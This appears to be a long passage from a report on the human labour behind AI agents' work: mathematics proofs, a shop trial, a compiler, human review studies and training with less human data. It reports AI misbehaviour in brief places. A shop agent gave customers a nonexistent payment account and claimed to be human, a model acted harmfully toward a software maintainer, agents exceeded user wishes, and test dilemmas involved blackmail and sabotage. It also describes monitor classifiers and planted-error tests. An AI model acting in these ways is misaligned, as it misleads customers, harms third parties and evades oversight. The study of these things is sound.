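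That group had about 10,000 agents. The answer came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as in the Fermat run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars". At that cost, choosing which problem to spend the computing on is itself an important human contribution. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions fit. OpenAI didn't run the same agents without that direction, so nobody can tell whether they would have found the proof anyway.

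The longer history of human work on the problem is disputed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a way to break fluid equations with an outside force. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up their approach about a year earlier with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and used language models to explore it. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations with a force can blow up. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI turned to the forced version after hearing about this work. He says the company first described its model as having simply been given the problem, and that the role of a whole team emerged only in conversation.

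OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the unpublished work, and acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge solved the forced Euler problem first. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. The official problem includes the forced version, so the agents did not need secret information to try it. But the rumour alone was useful, because OpenAI learned from it that these problems might now be solvable.

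Even on OpenAI's account, counting the hours its staff spent that week would leave out the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa programme. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the model had learned from human mathematics in training. This work is part of the labour behind the whole system and supports many other results.

### Hundreds of manuscripts from single prompts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that staff had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So for most problems, people chose the question and did nothing more until the model answered.

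The work of checking grew accordingly. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and around 400 had none. Even at ten hours per paper, which is optimistic for research mathematics, a referee would need 4,000 hours to read those 400. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

Lean code does not always verify the main result of the paper it accompanies. Buzzard counts 290 results with code and finds that in around 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean" might assume the main result had been verified, and would need an expert to find out that it still required an ordinary referee.

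Later in October OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues added that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Computer checking does not cover citations, and readers who judge the result by its reference list would underestimate how much people had contributed.

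### Runs without a proof checker

An agent that runs a business gets no such verdict on its decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in spring 2025 in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose products, set prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who argued for one, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It failed to accept \$100 for soft drinks that sold online for \$15. For a while, it also claimed to be a person who could make deliveries in a blazer.

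Each of these decisions was a valid action, and no program was in place to reject it. Some of the losses became obvious only after the stock was gone. Anthropic tried again with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The losses largely stopped, but people still had to do the physical work and step in when the agents got into awkward situations with customers.

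Large programs fall between a shop and a theorem in how fully their success can be checked, because tests cover part of what matters. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. The work took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost about \$20,000.

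Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but put most of the effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and kept overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini got around this by using GCC, an established compiler that people had built over decades, to compile most of the files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux, and the code it produced ran slowly. The tests had helped the agents get very far, but did not measure speed or how easily others could extend the compiler's code.

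Both trials used models older than those behind the autumn's mathematics, but this explains only part of the difference, since Epoch AI's staff were still rejecting or sending back office work by the leading models in November. When nobody checks an agent's work, its mistakes can also affect other people. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in a July 2026 test, an Anthropic model acted harmfully towards a real software project and its maintainer, although no harm resulted.

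| Run | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Published proof, Mathlib, code from two projects, Prove2Me, one-line goal | Change of platform after failed attempts; occasional priorities | Recompilation, tests with two kernels, outside review |
| Finite simple groups | 15,000 pages of proofs, earlier Lean code, plan with 108 milestones | Deletion of misdirected work, new task plan, ideas from specialists | Shorter route found; definitions still to check |
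| Navier–Stokes | Research on forced equations, choice of problems and versions | Transfer of agents and ideas between groups, a newer model | Settling of credit |
| 722 manuscripts | Choice of about 4,000 problems | Mostly nothing beyond one prompt | Withdrawal of three papers; refereeing of those without full Lean proofs |
| Yang–Mills | Earlier mathematical physics | – | Review by five experts, correction of credit |
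| Office shop | Tools, starting money, instructions | Restocking, correction of false claims | New tools and procedures |
| C compiler | Tests and working environment, GCC | A way past the shared bug | Remaining faults and slow output to fix |

### How often such runs work

Of these reports, only Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives a rough count of the problems attempted. It reports solutions or progress on 372 of roughly 4,000 problems, or about 9%. That rate is remarkable because most were open research questions and the model received little more than one prompt for each. Still, the model made no reported progress on the rest. "Progress" can also fall well short of a solution, and OpenAI chose the problems, so the rate would not carry over to another set.

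We have only a partial count of the attempts behind the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and announced one solution that week, but it had moved agents away from the other problems, so they hardly got a fair trial. Anthropic mentions its failed attempts at Fermat's theorem because a success followed them. If the Prove2Me run had also failed, the public might never have heard of any of these attempts.

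A company that starts enough ambitious projects will usually have something to show. With 20 independent projects, each of which has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

A customer who saw only a successful run could easily mistake a method that works 10% of the time for a dependable one. The case reports would be much better evidence of reliability if companies announced, before starting the agents, which attempts they would make and what human help they planned to give.

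## Studies of what human checking adds and costs

Proof-checking software spares mathematicians most of the work of refereeing. In most other jobs, a person has to read what an agent produced and decide whether it is good enough. The time this takes often determines whether handing over the task was worthwhile.

### When delegation saves time

Suppose a task would take a person $T$ minutes. Delegating it costs $I$ minutes of instruction and $C$ minutes of checking. If the agent fails, which happens with probability $q$, putting things right costs another $R$ minutes. Delegation saves time on average if

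$$T > I + C + qR$$

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, instructing an agent to do it takes five minutes, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. If the person has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails, redoing adds $0.2 \times 60 = 12$ minutes on average. With ten minutes of checking, the total is 27 minutes, less than half the time the person would need without the agent. With 40 minutes of checking, the total is 57 minutes, a saving of only three minutes.

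Faster checking can therefore save more time than a better agent. In the 57-minute case, raising the agent's success rate from 80% to 99% would reduce the total to about 46 minutes, while cutting the checking to ten minutes would reduce it to 27. With a ten-minute check, even an agent that succeeds 30% of the time saves three minutes.

The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the checker catches only a share $d$ of them, and each missed failure later costs $L$ minutes, the expected time is

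$$I + C + q\,[\,dR + (1-d)L\,]$$

If the ten-minute check catches half of the failures and each missed failure adds five hours, the average is 51 minutes, slightly less than the 57 minutes with a 40-minute check that catches everything. If each missed failure adds ten hours, the average with the quick check rises to 81 minutes, which is longer than the person would take to do the task alone. The value of delegation therefore depends heavily on how many errors people catch, which psychologists began studying long before language models existed.

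### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own judgement. It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues. People using an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while people without an aid missed 3%.

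Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better but were still often misled.

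The radiologists could still be better off with the software. Suppose a reader is right 80% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. If the software's advice is correct 95% of the time, the reader's overall accuracy with it is 87%. Automation bias makes people poor at catching the software's errors, but they can still do better on average because it makes few of them.

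People may also check better AI less carefully. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, also described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If an agent's failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, but its user catches 50% of failures instead of 80%, the share of tasks with an unnoticed failure rises from 4% to 5%.

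### People with AI against the better of the two

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' $g$). People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from this work in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. The people using the AI did worse than the AI alone because they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

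According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), combining people with AI reduced performance when the task was to make a decision and improved it when the task was to create something. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both. The newest experiments, from 2022 and 2023, showed no overall loss, so it is unclear whether the loss was limited to an older kind of software.

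Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it, and an average combination does worse than about 64% of results from the better performer alone.

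There is less evidence for the loss than for the gain, because only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone. The method may also slightly exaggerate the loss, because choosing the better performer after seeing the results favours whichever one was lucky. Most of these experiments gave people an AI's advice on a task they were doing themselves, rather than asking them to inspect an agent's finished work. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that adding a person to a strong system must make it more accurate. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

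Agents did most of the work in this study. They screened more than 15,000 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and call this a sanity check because they did it themselves and the sample was small.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code's permission prompts are one of the largest examples of human checking so far. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

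A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because most requests may deserve approval. If two of 1,000 requests are dangerous, one user might read everything and refuse those two along with 28 that are merely unhelpful. Another might refuse 30 unhelpful requests and approve both dangerous ones. Both users would have an approval rate of 97%. The rise from 93% could mean that people became careless or that the agent made fewer foolish requests.

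Telling the two users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

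Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", a model that reviews an agent's actions in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding the human check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Instead, they caught a smaller share of those commands than of the ones it blocked.

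The testers had less reason to be careful than programmers whose own files are at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but they were working on somebody else's code in a setting where mistakes could do no damage. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for people protecting their own work, although the decline over a session fits older research on automation. The study also concerns a product that Anthropic sells, and it served to justify a change that makes the product more convenient.

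The classifier's error rate varies between tests. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. In the cases it missed, it had often identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic described the switch to auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been approving every action carefully.

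In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team customers. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic reports serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

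### How carefully people review agents' code

Reviewing finished code gives a person more context and time than answering a permission prompt, but reviewers still show signs of fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most.

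Approvals of human code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. But the agents received updates during those months, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, so they could not rule this out. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), looked for fatigue in the wording of the comments and suggests that the change may be too small to show there.

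*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests and reached a different conclusion. Reviews became less detailed and more permissive after developers started working with agents, but they changed in the same way among 228 developers whose projects had no agents. The developers who used agents tested slightly more and wrote longer descriptions of their changes. The two studies disagree because one made its comparison with human code in the same projects and the other with people in different projects. Neither study counted the faults that reviewers missed.

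Companies seem to have responded to coding agents by reviewing more. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared software firms before and after they adopted AI tools, making use of differences in when firms adopted them. In the August version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, coding agents led to 30% more lines of code. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent more code back for revision.

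A November version has data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the rise in finished tasks is now 13.7%, a borderline result, compared with 44% for lines of code. The time from submitting a change to its approval rose by 56%. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. These percentages have different bases. An engineer who used to code for 20 hours a week and review for five would spend 4.5 fewer hours coding and 2.2 more reviewing, so the extra review would take up nearly half of the time saved.

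Reported bugs did not change significantly, which suggests that the extra review was effective. Woodruff, a software developer, had argued days earlier that most teams were rubber-stamping AI code, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He still suspects that companies that pay for detailed records of their engineers' work are more disciplined than most. The reviewers were hard to replace, since 83% of reviews came from people who already knew the code.

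*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found the same narrowing on a larger scale. AI tools up to and including autonomous agents raised coding activity by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The paper attributes the narrowing to human bottlenecks. Some of it may instead occur because agents make it easy to write code that nobody needs to release.

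### Time saved, as reported and as measured

People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20%. Instructing the AI and checking its output take time that is easy to forget when the code appears in seconds.

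Those tools are now old, and repeating the experiment has become difficult. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second round, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers. Developers returning from the first round took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR believes the true saving was larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and these were probably the tasks where it helped most. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so nobody could tell exactly how long a task had taken.

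Two other METR studies from 2026 relied on estimates. In one, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff and judge how long the work would have taken without AI. In the other, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Converting all the results to the same unit makes them easier to compare:

| Evidence | Minutes for an hour's work with AI |
|---|---|
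| Early 2025, developers' own estimate | 48 |
| Early 2025, measured | 71 (range 61 to 83) |
| Late 2025, measured, returning developers | 49 (range 37 to 65) |
| Late 2025, measured, new developers | 58 (range 51 to 65) |
| January 2026, estimated from transcripts | about 5 to 40, depending on the person |
| Early 2026, median in the survey | 20 |

The ranges for the measured results are confidence intervals. Models improved between the first row and the last, so the table doesn't show that the survey's respondents were wrong. But their answer of 20 minutes is far outside anything METR has measured across developers' ordinary tasks, and METR calls its transcript figures a soft upper bound on the real gain.

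Part of the difference comes from what people count. The survey's median speed-up was threefold, but when METR asked how much more valuable people's work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a day and count seven hours saved, even though the display would not have been worth building without AI. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier overestimate, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

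InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers an annual survey by the software company Atlassian. The share of developers who said that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. Probably either people now compare AI with last year's tools instead of with none, or checking takes up more of the time saved. The tools are unlikely to have become less useful, since the models improved so much.

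### Fewer readings in breast screening

Breast screening is one field where researchers have reduced human checking and followed the outcomes long enough to see the effect. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in European screening. In the other, software first scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores.

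Radiologists working with the software found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in reading, close to the 50% maximum possible with a radiologist still reading every examination.

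The results are hard to apply to agents. The software did one narrow job, a radiologist still read every examination, and later diagnoses revealed many of the cancers that screening had missed. An office that uses an agent to write reports seldom learns so reliably which ones were wrong. But the trial shows that radiologists' known tendency to follow wrong advice did not prevent a good overall result, and that a second reader can be more useful when reserved for the cases most likely to need one.

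### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and judging whether someone should get credit, but an ordinary coding agent would usually not count as high-risk. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of the danger of automation bias.

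The Act, passed in 2024, set a starting date of August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects that people often cannot provide the oversight such rules require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and compared what they expected of overseers with research on how people use algorithms. In that research, people generally failed to recognise when an algorithm was wrong, and telling them to use their judgement did not solve the problem. Green argues that such rules can do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame for its mistakes to the person overseeing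 it. He wants agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they use the system.

The testers' approval of 86% of the dangerous commands strongly supports Green's objection, at least where checking means answering one prompt after another. The usual reply is that oversight can focus on the most important decisions. Anthropic's users refuse only 3% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People evidently engage more with plans, but they may reject one simply because they prefer another approach, so the rejections don't prove that they spot dangerous plans. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic opposes rules requiring approval of every action and favours ensuring that people can monitor an agent and step in. Article 14 is compatible with this approach because it requires oversight that suits the risk and the system's degree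 of autonomy.

Somebody or something still has to choose what a person checks. If a classifier does it, nobody will look at the dangers it misses, which were 11% of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. Simon Willison, a programmer whose criticism Resilient Cyber describes, would rather restrict which files and network connections an agent can reach, because such limits do not depend on a model's judgement. They also reduce how much a person has to catch.

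An organisation can test its remaining human checks as Anthropic did, by planting errors and counting how many its overseers catch. To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least nine in ten, it would need about 30 planted errors and no misses. It would also have to spread the errors thinly through real work, because people who expect a test every few minutes will pay more attention than usual.

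## Experiments in training models with less human data

People have to check an agent's work on every new task, whereas a model can reuse what it learns from a piece of training labour. Since 2022, researchers have used programs and other models to do some of that training labour. Their experiments show how much human labour this can save and what people still have to supply.

### What a reward model learns from people

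In RLHF, the reward model learns from people's choices between answers. For each pair, training adjusts the scores $r$ to reduce

$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer at 2 and another at 1. If the contractor chose the higher-scoring answer, the loss is 0.31 and training changes the scores little. If the contractor chose the lower-scoring answer, the loss is 1.31 and training raises that answer's score relative to the other's.

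The reward model's scores depend on how consistently people choose. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would result if each of them independently picked the more popular answer 84% of the time. If their departures from the popular answer are random, extra comparisons average them out. But Jafari and colleagues found systematic differences among the three psychiatrists who graded AI answers about mental health. Some consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and on one criterion they agreed less than they would have by chance. Averaging hides such differences, because an answer scored 1, 3 and 5 has the same average as one scored 3 by all three raters, and a reward model trained on averages would treat the two alike.

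A model can copy one expert's judgement fairly well and still disagree with the next expert, so somebody still has to decide which expert it should copy. In *CALICO*, Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders label messages that people had sent to companion chatbots. The coders gave the same label for intimacy only 34.8% of the time. The researchers then used each coder's labels to tune separate instructions for a labelling model. Instructions tuned to the first coder matched that coder's labels on 75% of new messages and the second coder's on 41%. Those tuned to the second coder matched that coder's labels on 71% and the first coder's on 51%. There were only 35 test messages, but the gaps are large.

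### A model as the judge

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, replaced many human judgements about harmful answers. People wrote a short list of principles. A model answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers against a principle, rewrote them, and then trained on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and Anthropic trained a reward model on its choices, much as it would have on contractors' choices. Human testers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained with ordinary RLHF. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

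The principles have since grown into a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It lists several Claude models as authors, so even the principles are no longer a purely human contribution.

AI judges can replace a lot of human labour. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged every pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled because models tend to favour one position. At a minute per judgement, this work would have taken people at least 4,400 hours. The questions came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them.

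### Scores that a program can compute

For code and mathematics, a program can often replace the judge altogether. Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers, and makes eight attempts. Two of them pass every test and score 1. The other six fail on lists with an even number of entries and score 0. DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

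$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of $+1.73$ and each failed one $-0.58$. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Nobody had to write a reference solution or explain what was wrong with the six failed attempts.

If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Problems therefore eventually become less useful for training as the model improves. With 16 attempts at a time, a problem that the model solves 99% of the time produces a mix of successes and failures only about 15% of the time. People or an automated process must then supply harder problems.

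DeepSeek used this method to train a model called R1-Zero without any demonstrations of how to reason. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer answers, recheck its steps and try alternatives. The published training settings imply that a program graded about 5.3 million attempts at about 208,000 problems. People supplied the problems, the correct answers or tests, and the enormous body of text used to pretrain the underlying model.

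R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and later about 800,000 more examples, most of them a model's own attempts that had passed a check. Human annotators verified some of the model-written reasoning. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which made it slightly worse at solving problems. Some of the human input that DeepSeek restored therefore served mainly to make the model pleasant to use, not to improve its reasoning.

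### Models that set their own problems

R1-Zero still needed a large supply of problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write the problems and solve them. Each problem involved a short program, and the model had to predict its output, find an input that would produce a given output, or work out the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. A code runner executed each proposed program, rejected those that failed and supplied the right answer.

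The model also earned a reward for setting useful problems. If it solved a problem in a share $\bar{r}$ of its attempts, the reward for having proposed it was

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model received a reward of 0.875 for proposing a problem that it solved once in eight attempts, and no reward for one that it always or never solved. As it improved, it had to propose harder problems to keep receiving the reward, so the supply of useful problems no longer ran out in the same way.

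Averaged over coding and mathematics tests, the trained model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable models, which had learned from tens of thousands of human-selected examples. Two 7-billion-parameter versions trained only on their own coding puzzles improved their mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points. However, "zero data" applies only to this last stage of training. The starting models had already learned from human text and code, and the one that had seen more code gained more. The researchers had also chosen the three kinds of puzzle and written the reward.

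### Generated tasks and workplaces

A coding puzzle needs only a code runner, but a task that trains an agent to do office work needs files, applications, a starting state and a grader that can inspect the result, all of which have to fit together. According to *AutoGym* (2026), asking a model to produce such tasks in one go works poorly for two reasons. Many of the tasks sound complicated but are easy for a model of similar ability, and unless someone specified the solution beforehand, a person or another model has to work out afterwards what would count as correct.

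Many generated tasks are also impossible. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), researchers found a way to complete only 48.6% of the tasks on websites that a model had generated. An agent training on the others gets a failing score however well it behaves. Simple rule-based checks and a single review by a model both missed many of the faults. Agents learned more after the researchers verified the environments thoroughly.

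*UI-Mate* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, is among the most complete attempts to automate the whole process. A model writes the code that sets up each task, and a separate model writes the grader from the task description alone. The grader must give 0 to the starting state and 1 to a finished example. Since both models could have misunderstood the task in the same way, Tencent also checks that the grader rejects a plausible but wrong result and accepts a correct result reached in a different way. The trained agent, with 27 billion parameters, fully completed 41% of 100 long office tasks, compared with about 23% for the model it started from.

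Some researchers avoid model-written tasks altogether. In *State2State* (2026), an agent explores a simulated world, and the states it reaches become goals for later attempts. A program checks each attempt by comparing its state with the goal. This improved agents in most of the settings tested. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvLunch*, derived practice tasks directly from databases and got a larger gain than from letting the model write tasks for the same databases, probably because a task taken from the environment comes with a correct result, while one that a model invents may not. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains search agents in fictional worlds that a program generates from rules, so a new task costs almost nothing to produce and its answer is known exactly. The paper acknowledges that environments curated by people have richer language and are closer to the work that matters.

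Agents can also take over the design of the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed methods and data, ran the training and tried again. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not help. The result depends on the faults being "well-characterized", a condition missing from the title of Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). People had already built the benchmarks that the agents used to check whether a fix had worked.

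Model-generated training tasks now extend well beyond puzzles, though most published experiments on generated environments use fairly small models. Frontier companies reveal little about their own environments, so it is hard to tell how many were written by models.

### Expert effort where models disagree

When people do contribute, it matters which cases they see. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, studied a project to label the strategies that tutors use with students. Two experts had met weekly for six months to refine a codebook, the written rules for applying each label. The researchers went back to the earliest version and had six models use it on 6,595 remarks. They measured disagreement on each remark as

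$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the $n$ models that chose label $c$. If all six agree, $D$ is 0, and if each chooses a different label, it is 1. A three-three split gives 0.39.

Experts then spent only a few additional hours labelling some of the most disputed remarks and explaining their reasons, and a model used the explanations to rewrite the rules. Models following the new codebook matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the codebook that had taken six months. When the experts instead answered a model's questions about the disputed cases, agreement was lower, at 60.5%. Methods that revised the instructions automatically, without expert labels, did worse than the unrevised first draft.

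The saving is smaller than it looks, because the researchers needed the experts' six months of labels to find out which codebook was best. The method also cannot find errors that all the models share. If six models choose the same wrong label, $D$ is 0 and no expert sees the case. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models often share errors.

Tencent's team returned to human data because its automatic pipeline kept only the runs in which an agent had succeeded. The training data therefore favoured tasks that agents could already do and environments that were easy to set up. The team added recordings of people doing real work in various applications. A model wrote the reasoning for each recording, but the team kept the person's original clicks and keystrokes. The human data was most useful for unusual tasks that agents could not yet finish.

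### Training on documents and reasons

Demonstrations show a model what to do in particular situations, but nobody can write one for every situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations would carry over to new situations better than demonstrations. They used fictional dilemmas in which an agent could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

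Training on about 10,000 model-written examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. The team then trained on conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma. This matched the best result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, although the AI in the conversations never had to act. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader audit. Training on very similar dilemmas had not improved results on such audits much, which is a reason to doubt low scores on any test that resembles the training data.

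Claude wrote almost all of this text. It drafted the users' questions, answered them, and rewrote the answers to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without the final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which reduced blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. People supplied the constitution, identified what earlier training had lacked, and went through many rounds of trial and error. A small amount of human writing could thus shape a large amount of training text.

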